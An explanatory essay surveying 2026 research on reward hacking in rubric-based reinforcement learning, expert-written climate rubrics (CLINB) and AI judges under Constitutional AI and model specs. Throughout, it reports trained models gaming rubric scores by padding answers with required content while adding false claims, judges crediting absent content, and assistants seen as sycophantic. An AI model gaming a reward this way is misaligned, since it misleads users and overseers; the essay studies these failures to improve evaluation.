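Training on a rubric can make a model's answers less accurate even when every criterion in the rubric is true. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports this result in medicine, and its experiments help to separate two causes. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters, even if the judge applies every criterion correctly. Both are forms of reward hacking, in which the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not.

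### Two training judges and an independent panel

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same. GPT-OSS-120B's judgments matched those of a panel of stronger models on about 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini's matched on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, but developers still use judges like it partly because it costs much less to run.

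The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and it took no part in training. It graded answers from successive versions of the model against the same rubrics the training judge used, so any difference between the panel's score and the training judge's score comes from the judging, not the rubrics.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. The team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 updates earlier:

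share of wrong new credits = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

In medicine this share rose from 39% to 65% during training, and in science from 63% to 75%. By the end, the whole panel rejected most of the credits that made up the apparent progress. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. The share in medicine rose by the same amount when GPT-4o-mini was used to train larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable model did not make up for a weak judge.

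Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause more directly by giving a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for self-praise in answers. In six of eight settings, the training score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell.

Mahmoud's team used language models to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge assumed something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted something related but less precise. On contested science, the last kind of error could mean marking an answer as stating that vaccines do not cause autism when it only mentions research on the subject. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but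 the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

Asking three expensive models to check every criterion costs a lot, so the team also proposes a warning sign that needs no panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program compares how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of (log probability without the rubric − log probability with the rubric)

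The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training, within 100 updates of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could have stopped training there. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept improving to the end, although the finished model had other faults that the rubric did not penalise. Developers can therefore use the gap to detect a bad judge, but not a bad rubric.

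### Higher rubric scores, more false claims

To study those other faults, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judge models compare answers from before and after training in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. Across 500 prompts, the panel chose the trained model's answer 85.8% of the time with the rubric, but chose the starting model's answer 78.4% of the time without it. On 432 prompts, neither vote was a tie. The panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the starting model without it on 70% of those 432.

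The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual correctness scale, 5 means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four errors, so a fall of 0.85 suggests slightly less than one extra false claim per answer.

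Length probably explains much of this. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to a given prompt met more of the criteria that ask for content, they made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false showed no such link. The extra errors still matter, because a parent who reads a long answer about vaccines may remember the one false sentence in it.

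One weakness of the comparison is that the preference for the starting model may come partly from the instructions for judging without a rubric. Those instructions told the models to prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a long list with several mistakes, and to include conciseness in their ratings.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Against experts' labels, its three models had macro F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, scored 0.80, so the panel was no better by this measure. Some of the credits that the panel rejected in that judge's runs may have been correct. The team also trained only one model per setting, so it could not measure how much results vary from run to run.

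The same pattern appeared more weakly on HealthBench, where the trained model's rubric score rose from 0.21 to 0.31 while its factual correctness fell by 0.42 and its overall rating by 0.24. HealthBench scores were the main evidence for several of the training methods described earlier. Those gains may be real improvements in coverage, but they do not show that the answers contain fewer errors.

### Why a false claim costs so little

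Mahmoud and colleagues divide criteria into presence-based ones, which give credit when an answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular format, and absence-based ones, which give credit when it avoids something, such as an error or an invented detail. When a language model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 of the prompts, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. Criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was true carried only 3.6%.

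Training improved answers on the presence-based criteria, which carried most of the weight. The share of these criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead. HealthBench gives absence-based criteria 22.5% of the weight, and accuracy fell less there. This is consistent with the weighting causing the loss of accuracy but doesn't prove it, since the team did not retrain the model with different weights.

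*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested what a rubric rewards before any training takes place. It measured how edits to a model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward, an ordinary weighted sum of criteria. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. A harmless paraphrase moved the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise.

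### An answer that states the consensus and endorses the myth

The same arithmetic can reward a popular misbelief. Suppose a parent asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the rubric contains these illustrative criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that signs of autism often become noticeable around the age of vaccination | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
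| States that measles can be fatal | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions that severe allergic reactions occur in rare cases | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Suggests discussing concerns with a doctor | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **0.80** | **1.00** |

The short answer is accurate throughout. The long one makes all five points, then falsely adds that the vaccine does cause autism in some vulnerable children. This claim contradicts the first criterion, but the answer still contains the required statement. A careful judge might refuse the credit, though the criterion's wording doesn't require that.

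The rubric could also include a criterion that the answer contains no medically incorrect statements. If that criterion has a weight of 0.28, which is 8.6% of the new total, the short answer scores 2.68/3.28, or 0.82, and the long one scores 3.00/3.28, or 0.91. The short, accurate answer scores higher only if the new criterion weighs more than 0.6, about 17% of the total.

Even this assumes that the judge always notices the false sentence. In the HealthBench figures that Kaul and Khurshid report, GPT-4.1 flagged only 45% of the answers in which two physicians both found errors. At that detection rate, the criterion would need a weight of more than 1.3, which is higher than the weight for stating the consensus.

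If the criterion names the myth, as in the food rubric, the judge is more likely to notice the false sentence, and a weight of 0.9 could be enough. But such a criterion would not cover an answer that blames the vaccine for an unlisted disorder.

### Omitting criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, propose a remedy that needs no new criteria. At each training step, a program leaves out a random share of the rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and scores all 16 answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary can satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, but under dropout it earns points for this only when that criterion is kept. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe this kind of exploitation as overfitting to a single estimate of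 what a good answer requires.

The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them every 20 steps with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions outside the training set. When training used all the rubric criteria, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Omitting about half of the criteria raised the average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Omitting 60% led to lower scores than omitting none.

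Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. The peaks were similar, so a developer who could check regularly with a strong judge might do almost as well by stopping training early.

The medical gains are also uncertain, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting only once. The 4-billion-parameter model gained the most, scoring 23.2% without dropout and 26.2% with half of the criteria omitted. But a second run with the same dropout setting scored 23.1%, slightly below the score without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance.

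Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which raised scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again comes from the medical 4-billion-parameter model, and in an earlier pair of runs the grouped version scored lower.

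For the vaccine example, the bigger problem lies in the team's own derivation. If a program omits each criterion with probability f, then before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

average advantage = (1 − f) × advantage under the full rubric

Random omission makes each update noisier, especially for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, but on average it leaves the same answers ahead. With the accuracy criterion at 0.28, the long answer leads the short one by 0.32 points before division by the total weight. With half the criteria omitted, it still leads by 0.16 on average, and the accuracy criterion is missing from about half the updates. The team suggests never omitting essential criteria but did not test this.

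### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to adding up points than to missing criteria, because easy points can offset a serious failure. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way replied with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians wrote for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

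The paper's remedy, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical protocol, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. Each group also has a failure clause, for instance that the answer delays urgent care:

credit for a group = the group's total weight if every criterion holds and the failure clause does not apply, otherwise 0

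The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's ordinary criteria for each conversation. For appropriateness, they used criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians and that played no part in training. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, with three runs for each trained version:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
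| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only by preventing most of the learning. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that the weighted sum causes some of the harm. Mahmoud's explanation, that rubrics omit important faults, could account for much of the rest. A single overall score, which also did best in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked as well as ProRubric in medicine. In science, though, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while simpler changes recovered at most 3.2.

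None of the trained versions in the table came close to the untrained model's appropriateness score. A model that imitated good example answers scored higher than the untrained one, at 66.3. Imitation had come last in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison used different answers and a different measure.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's groups and also graded the results. It agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did. The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compare answers without a rubric, and the two disagreed about science. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum in 1% of the science comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. In medicine both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of cases respectively. A developer who relied on one strong judge in science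 could therefore conclude that either model was better, depending on the judge.

In the vaccine example, a developer could put the first two criteria in one group and the other three in a second, then add a clause that fails the first group if an answer attributes autism to the vaccine. The long answer would then lose the first group's points and score 1.3/3.0, or 0.43. The short answer would score 0.57, with full points for the first group and none for the second. An accurate answer that made all five points would score 1.00. The clause works here because the myth is well known, but a judge still has to recognise it in the answer.

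### Credit for content that is absent

A failure clause does not help when a judge credits statements that an answer never makes. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found that judges usually still gave credit after the content that earned it was deleted. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of their credits, respectively.

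Their method asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the available evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three. A further score, for how well the evidence supports the answer's claims as a whole, limits the total:

reward = min(weighted criterion score, support for the whole answer) × (1 + quality) / 2

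Quality is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Between stages of training, the method rewords unclear criteria and gives more weight to those the model often fails. A smaller part of the training signal comes from a separate model that tries to answer factual questions using only the trained model's response.

Fan and Yoon tested the trained models partly on PubMedQA, where a model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe. The test has an answer key, so its scores do not depend on an AI judge. Compared with ordinary GRPO and a fixed judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy from 72.4% to 78.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 70.0% to 76.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 51.6% to 72.0% for a small Gemma model. However, other variants of the training algorithm achieved most of these gains, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Removing the evidence checks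 lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench's hardest conversations by 1.2 points. Each figure comes from one training run.

The limit on the total is the part most relevant to contested science. If a judge rated the support for the long vaccine answer at 0.4 because of its false claim, the reward could not exceed 0.4, however many criteria the answer met. Nobody would have to list the myth in advance. But the judge would have to identify the claim as unsupported, using either its training or evidence the developer supplies. A judge that had learned the misconception would leave the reward at 1.00.

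## Climate rubrics written with IPCC authors

Most tests of expert-written rubrics concern medicine, but *CLINB* (Chen Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) concerns climate change. The team came mainly from Google DeepMind and universities, and included people who had written reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *CLINB* is the closest of the rubric studies to contested science, but it evaluates models and does not train them.

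### Three groups of people

Six of the paper's authors, all senior scientists, oversaw the work. Five are climate scientists who have had leading roles in IPCC reports and the US National Climate Assessment, and the sixth specialises in climate finance. They did not have time to write hundreds of answers, so the team recruited 40 academics with relevant knowledge, mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. It also recruited 17 people who run workshops for Climate Fresk, an organisation that explains IPCC reports to the public.

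The team wanted to see what motivated people could achieve without deep specialist knowledge, but these workshop leaders had more academic experience than most members of the public. Nine had doctorates, and ten had written or co-written a scientific paper.

The questions came from users of ChatClimate, a chatbot that searches a database of IPCC reports before it answers (*AI-Chatbots help understand IPCC Reports*, Springer Nature Communities). The senior scientists chose about 30 questions on each of six topics that matched their expertise, including extreme weather, climate finance and ways of cutting emissions.

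### Labelling questions by how settled they are

The senior scientists gave each question one of three labels. High Confidence questions (35.7%) have answers in authoritative sources, Advanced questions (35.1%) require technical sophistication, and Open questions (29.2%) are ones that specialists still actively debate.

A rubric writer could use labels like these to decide how much certainty to reward. A rubric should penalise false balance on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet and false precision on how much warming doubling its concentration would cause. If someone wrongly labelled a settled question Open, the rubric would reward false balance.

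The labels would need changes for contested science. "Advanced" describes how technical a question is, and a technical question may be settled or unsettled. The labels also don't show whether the public accepts the specialists' answer, so a developer would have to add that from opinion polls.

CLINB's AI judge does not receive the labels. It applies the same guideline to every question. The guideline requires answers to convey uncertainty and to mention significant contradicting evidence if it exists "within the scientific community". Under that wording, public doubt is not a reason to present two sides.

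The ranking of models was similar for all three labels. CLINB compares models only with one another, so the ranking would stay the same if every model did equally worse on open questions. The similar rankings therefore do not establish that models answer open questions as well as settled ones.

### From answers to rubrics

In the first phase, the recruited academics and workshop leaders edited answers drafted by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, correcting an outline first and then a full draft. Each question received at least three of these edited answers, plus one that the model wrote alone using web searches and one that it made by merging the others. This produced 1,330 candidate answers in total. Of the human-edited answers, the academics edited 92% and the workshop leaders edited 8%.

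In the second phase, the same people compared the answers in pairs, leaving out any they had edited, and marked how one was better. They recorded 8,654 preferences, about two for each pair. Often answer A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so counting votes could not settle which answer was best.

In the third phase, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used all the answers and votes for each question to draft a rubric. Each rubric lists essential facts and common mistakes, then describes what an answer must do to earn each range of scores from 0 to 10. The senior scientists corrected these drafts.

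One question was about the CESM1 Large Ensemble, a set of many runs of a single climate model. According to Gemini's account of how it drafted the rubric, the answer with the most votes named the wrong version of the model's atmospheric component, CAM4 instead of CAM5. Some raters had pointed out the error, so Gemini made technical accuracy a separate criterion. A rubric can therefore protect against a popular mistake, as long as at least one rater notices it.

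### What the senior scientists corrected

The senior scientists thought the drafts were an impressive start, but found that some lacked depth or left out critical details. One, on limiting warming to a given target, needed to include scenarios in which the temperature overshoots it.

Some drafts were also too confident, which Chen Huebscher and colleagues attribute to the published literature. Researchers and journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none, so a model that relies on published findings can overestimate how well established the effect is.

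The drafts also needed a more critical examination of the questions' premises. This is especially important for contested science, where users' questions often assume something false. If someone asks why the planet stopped warming, the answer should say that it hasn't. A rubric written as if the premise were true would instead reward answers that explain why warming stopped.

Despite these faults, the models' scores changed by no more than the margin of error when the judge used the uncorrected drafts. The drafts already drew on the recruited raters' knowledge. The scores are also averages over about 200 questions, so an important correction to a few of the drafts might not noticeably change them.

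*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes how 13 climate scientists turned a Gemini draft into a report on the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat through the Atlantic. The scientists kept the themes of 94% of the draft's sentences. But they rejected its claim of "full scientific consensus" that the circulation is weakening, and they lowered the confidence level that humans are causing the weakening from medium to low. A rubric based on the draft would have rewarded models for asserting a consensus that does not exist.

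The study covers only one topic, so it cannot show how often such corrections are needed. In a survey afterwards, 62% of the scientists said they had seen the assistant be sycophantic, so a less knowledgeable group might have ended up with a draft that repeated the group's own mistakes.

### The disagreement over GPT-5

CLINB tested six leading models of 2025 and the highest-ranked human-edited answer to each question. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair of answers six times, three in each order, using the rubric, the general guidelines and a check of whether the links in each answer worked. The recruited academics also compared answers from the top five sources, with three people rating each pair.

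The results are Elo scores, which come from the same Bradley-Terry model that developers use to fit reward models. On the usual scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Source of answers | AI judge | Recruited academics | Senior scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1150 ± 19 | 906 ± 18 | 1040 ± 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1135 ± 19 | 1115 ± 20 | 1149 ± 111 |
| o3 | 1018 ± 18 | 950 ± 20 | 959 ± 114 |
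| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 969 ± 18 | 1015 ± 18 | 943 ± 144 |
| Best human-edited answer | 945 ± 18 | 1015 ± 20 | 910 ± 115 |

The judge ranked GPT-5 first, but the academics ranked it last. GPT-5 would beat the human-edited answer in 76% of comparisons by the judge's scores, but in only 35% by the academics'.

The senior scientists then rated 72 of the comparisons where the judge and the academics disagreed. Their ranking matched the judge's except that they put Claude Opus 4.1 ahead of GPT-5. By their scores, GPT-5 would beat the human-edited answer 68% of the time.

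This is weak evidence that the judge was right. Five sources make ten pairings, so the 72 comparisons average only about seven per pairing. The senior scientists' interval for GPT-5 also overlaps with those of all four other sources. The sample contains only cases where the judge and the academics disagreed, so it could not reveal mistakes they shared.

The senior scientists had corrected the rubrics that the judge used, but that probably isn't why they agreed with it, since the judge rated GPT-5 about as highly when the team removed the question-specific rubrics.

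### Is familiarity the explanation?

Chen Huebscher and colleagues tentatively attribute the academics' ratings to familiarity with Gemini's style. The academics had worked with Gemini's text in the first two phases, whereas GPT-5 writes more tersely and uses more mathematical notation. The researchers also note that the academics penalised GPT-5 and o3 for lacking images, which the senior scientists considered less important.

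Familiarity alone does not explain the results very well. The academics' favourite was Claude Opus 4.1, which had no part in the earlier phases. Their scores for separate qualities suggest a different cause:

| Source of answers | Knowledge | Presentation | Citations | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 975 | 902 | 970 | 633 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1067 | 1098 | 1244 | 862 |
| o3 | 1078 | 935 | 808 | 716 |
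| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 970 | 1062 | 1043 | 1042 |
| Best human-edited answer | 831 | 922 | 842 | 1486 |

The academics scored the presentation of the human-edited answers only slightly above GPT-5's, which suggests they weren't simply favoring a familiar style. They also rated GPT-5 well ahead of those answers on knowledge. The two differed far more on images than on anything else. o3's results are also consistent with images driving the overall scores, since it scored well on knowledge but poorly on images and overall.

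The academics may also have found facts hard to check. Their scores varied much less for knowledge than for images, and the paper suggests that they lacked the time to verify every technical detail. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, who had no special training, also missed factual errors. The CLINB team also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, a weaker model that was worse at connecting claims with evidence. Its scores were closer to the academics' view, with GPT-5 falling from 1,157 to 1,096 and the human-edited answers rising from 945 to 1,010.

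The stronger judge also made mistakes. It gave GPT-5 a score of 905 for images although GPT-5 had supplied none, perhaps because it gave higher marks for everything when the answer was good. Some of the disagreement may also come from different assumptions about the intended reader, since a member of the public could reasonably prefer a chart to an equation. The team could separate these explanations by asking academics who have never worked with Gemini's answers to rate GPT-5's answers with and without suitable images.

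The senior scientists did not always choose the answer that scored higher on their own rubric. On a question about the best data and tools for modelling and disclosing climate risk, they preferred a model's answer for its clarity and style. The judge preferred the human-edited answer, mainly because the rubric called for a detailed discussion of uncertainty. On that criterion, the judge gave the human-edited answer 9.5 out of 10 and the model's answer 5. So presentation may sway even leading specialists, and a rubric can keep the judge focused on the points that specialists consider important.

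### Who counts as an expert

The workshop leaders wrote slightly better answers than the academics did, even when academics were the raters. In the academics' ratings, the workshop leaders' answers scored 1,048 and fellow academics' answers scored 1,013, which corresponds to the workshop leaders winning about 55% of comparisons. The workshop leaders made more comments, ran more searches and added more evidence. This effort may have made up for less specialist knowledge, but the team did not assign effort at random, and nine of the 17 workshop leaders had doctorates.

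Chen Huebscher and colleagues think the workshop leaders were worse than the academics at telling good answers from bad ones, because the workshop leaders' ratings produced similar scores for different kinds of answer. The figures do not clearly support this, since the workshop leaders' scores ranged more widely (984 to 1,066) than the academics' (997 to 1,048). A wide spread would not show accuracy anyway, because a rater can be confidently wrong.

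Human editing seems to have added little on average. A human-edited answer ranked first on 70.3% of questions in the second phase, about as often as expected by chance. The number of comparisons in CLINB implies about 198 questions with an average of 6.7 candidate answers each, of which 4.7, or 70%, had a human editor.

The best human-edited answers also did poorly against the leading models, even though the team entered only the highest-ranked one for each question and the editors, unlike the models, could search the web. The judge placed the edited answers below four of the six models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead was within the margin of error. The academics' overall ratings put only Claude Opus 4.1 clearly ahead of the edited answers, but the academics agreed with the judge that these answers showed the weakest knowledge of the five sources. The paper attributes this to the model that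 helped the editors, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was weaker than the leading models.

These results suggest that a developer should choose experts to suit the task and question, rather than by credentials alone. Noticing that an answer names CAM4 instead of CAM5 requires someone who knows that climate model. Deciding whether there is a consensus on the Atlantic circulation requires people who know the current research and its conflicts. For a settled question, which includes the central questions of publicly contested science, a careful person working from a major assessment may be enough. CLINB does not directly test whether such a person is enough, because it does not report the workshop leaders' results by label.

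Experts' time may also be better spent judging how certain a claim is than polishing answers. Buck's team thought the two most consequential corrections to its draft were the changes to the consensus claim and the confidence level. Each concerned a single statement that could affect many rubrics.

### Invented references

The models invented 10% to 25% of their references, with o3 at the top of that range. When the prompt required an image, they invented 50% to 80% of the image links. The models had no search tool and had to produce web addresses from memory, so these rates may not apply to chatbots that can look up sources.

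A source can be real even when its link is dead. The answer on climate risk, for example, included a broken link to IFRS S2, an existing international standard for climate disclosures. The team instructed the judge to treat any claim without a valid reference as missing, so a true statement with a bad link could receive no credit.

Question-specific rubrics partly undid this strictness, because the judge often gave high marks to unsupported statements that matched them. If a developer used such scores as a training reward, a model could learn to state the required facts and cite sources regardless of whether they support those facts. A user who doubts climate science and finds that the sources don't support the answer would then have a reason to distrust it, even though it is correct.

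### Questions from people who doubt the science

CLINB mainly tests whether models can explain technical subjects. All its questions came from users of ChatClimate, a chatbot built on IPCC reports, and these users probably trust the IPCC already. By contrast, Bulian and colleagues, whose earlier study supplied CLINB's guidelines, took a third of their questions from climate myths.

Figures from a similar chatbot suggest that few such users ask about denial. *ClimateQ&A* (2024) groups questions on climate sceptics with those on death and survival in a category called "Feelings". This category contains 101 of 3,425 questions, or 2.9%, according to *Synthetic Sources* (2026), an audit of citations in AI search engines. The share of sceptical questions could be higher, because larger categories include questions about the evidence for climate change and whether a consensus exists.

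Rubrics based on IPCC reports could address most of the climate topics that people ask about. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared the topics in the IPCC's latest full assessment with those of climate questions on Reddit and in three collections of questions to chatbots, and found similarities of 82% to 88%. But a rubric written for a curious user may not mention the myth that a sceptical user has in mind when asking about the same topic.

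A high knowledge score also does not guarantee that a model recognises false claims. Science News' *Spotting climate misinformation with AI requires expertly trained models* reports on a study in which general-purpose models, including the older GPT-4, classified false climate claims less well than models trained on expert-selected data.

A developer could adapt CLINB's method by collecting answers to questions that contain climate myths and asking scientists to correct the rubrics drafted from them. But the rubrics might become less useful as training changes how the model writes. Removing the question-specific rubrics from CLINB moved the human-edited answers to last place and hardly changed the leading models' scores. Gemini had drafted those rubrics from human-edited answers and answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they listed the strengths and mistakes of that kind of answer. Scientists would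 have to keep revising the rubrics to cover the model's new mistakes.

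## Written principles applied by an AI judge

A rubric covers one question or one class of questions, and experts have to revise it as a model makes new kinds of mistakes. An AI judge can apply written principles to questions that no expert foresaw, but it has to supply the scientific facts itself.

### Critique, revision and comparison

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced this method in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted to train a model to avoid harmful answers without paying people to label them. They started with a model that earlier preference training had made helpful but not harmless.

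In the first stage, this model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. The researchers then picked a principle at random from a list of 16 and told the model to criticise its answer using that principle and write a better one. They repeated this several times with other principles, then trained a second model to imitate the revised answers.

Suppose a user writes that the MMR vaccine gave her nephew autism, and the model agrees. If the model then critiques its answer using a principle about identifying anything false or harmful, it might point out that large studies have found no link between the vaccine and autism, and its revision would correct the claim. But a model that had learned the misconception might criticise only the tone of its answer, and its revision would then repeat the false claim in a kinder tone.

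The second stage replaced human comparisons with a judge model's. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and the judge read both answers and a randomly chosen principle, then picked A or B. The researchers used the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so 0.8 for A counted like an 80–20 split among raters. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained against it in the usual way.

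In one version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. It then gave nearly all the probability to one answer, and training on such confident labels led to extreme answers, so the researchers kept every label between 40% and 60%. In the earlier worked example, a 60–40 split for the false answer raised the share of endorsing answers from 20% to 65%, and a 90–10 split raised it above 99.9%. The limit therefore reduces the damage from a mistaken judge, but it also weakens the effect of a correct one, which would lower the share to about 3% instead of almost to zero.

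Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harmlessness, at a similar level of helpfulness. The principles mainly covered toxic, dangerous or illegal content, so the experiment provides little evidence about scientific accuracy.

### What an AI judge removes

When a model compares answers, no individual rater's belief about vaccines enters the comparison. The developer also does not have to find, train or screen people for each subject, and can have the same judge compare millions of answers.

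Bai and colleagues used AI labels only for harmlessness. People still judged which answers were more helpful, and the reward model learned from both sets of labels. A rater who believes that vaccines cause autism might well rate an answer as more helpful if it agrees with that belief.

Suppose people and an AI judge vote on the same answers about vaccines, and a false answer gets 60% of the human votes and 10% of the AI votes. It wins a majority only if people cast more than 80% of all votes. If the developer limits the AI labels to between 40% and 60%, the false answer's AI share rises to 40%, and it wins if people cast more than half of all votes. A developer who adds an AI judge therefore still needs to know what share of the votes comes from people and what those people believe.

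The judge may also carry over a bias from its own training. In the step-by-step version, Bai and colleagues used a judge that had already been preference-trained on human votes. If that training had led it to favour agreement with the user, it could have applied the same preference when comparing answers and passed it to the new model without any further human votes. A principle against flattery might counteract the bias if the judge recognised flattery.

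### Two current texts on evidence and disagreement

Anthropic published its current constitution, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. It is written for Claude and is much longer than the 2022 list. It mostly explains considerations for the model to weigh, with only a few absolute rules. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec is meant mainly for people.

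Both companies ask for truthfulness, but Anthropic gives more detail on how a model should treat evidence. It wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when it has good reason. OpenAI's post has no comparable passage about official bodies.

Anthropic's principle could help or harm a model's answers on contested science. After the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website in November 2025, a judge applying the principle could still prefer the answer that vaccines do not cause autism. But a judge that had learned a popular misconception could use the same principle to reject a correct official statement.

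Anthropic treats false balance partly as a matter of honesty. It wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to remain factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. It also considers it cowardly to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. Under these principles, a judge should mark down an answer that calls the safety of genetically modified food a matter of opinion. To do so, the judge has to recognise that specialists largely agree. If it mistakes public disagreement for scientific disagreement, it will reward that answer.

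Anthropic's definition of deception also covers true statements that mislead through selective emphasis. A judge applying this definition could mark down the kind of answer that Bulian's climate raters found incomplete even though Wikipedia supported every claim.

OpenAI's Model Spec makes objectivity and truthfulness defaults that a user can change only with an explicit instruction. A model may pick up a user's preferred tone from context, but its factual stance should not "quietly drift based on vibes". If a user mentions that she doubts climate science and then asks whether people are warming the planet, she has not asked for different facts, so the model should give her the same answer as anyone else. Asking for the best argument a sceptic could make is an explicit instruction. An earlier edition had a rule for such requests, which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as presenting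 perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion.

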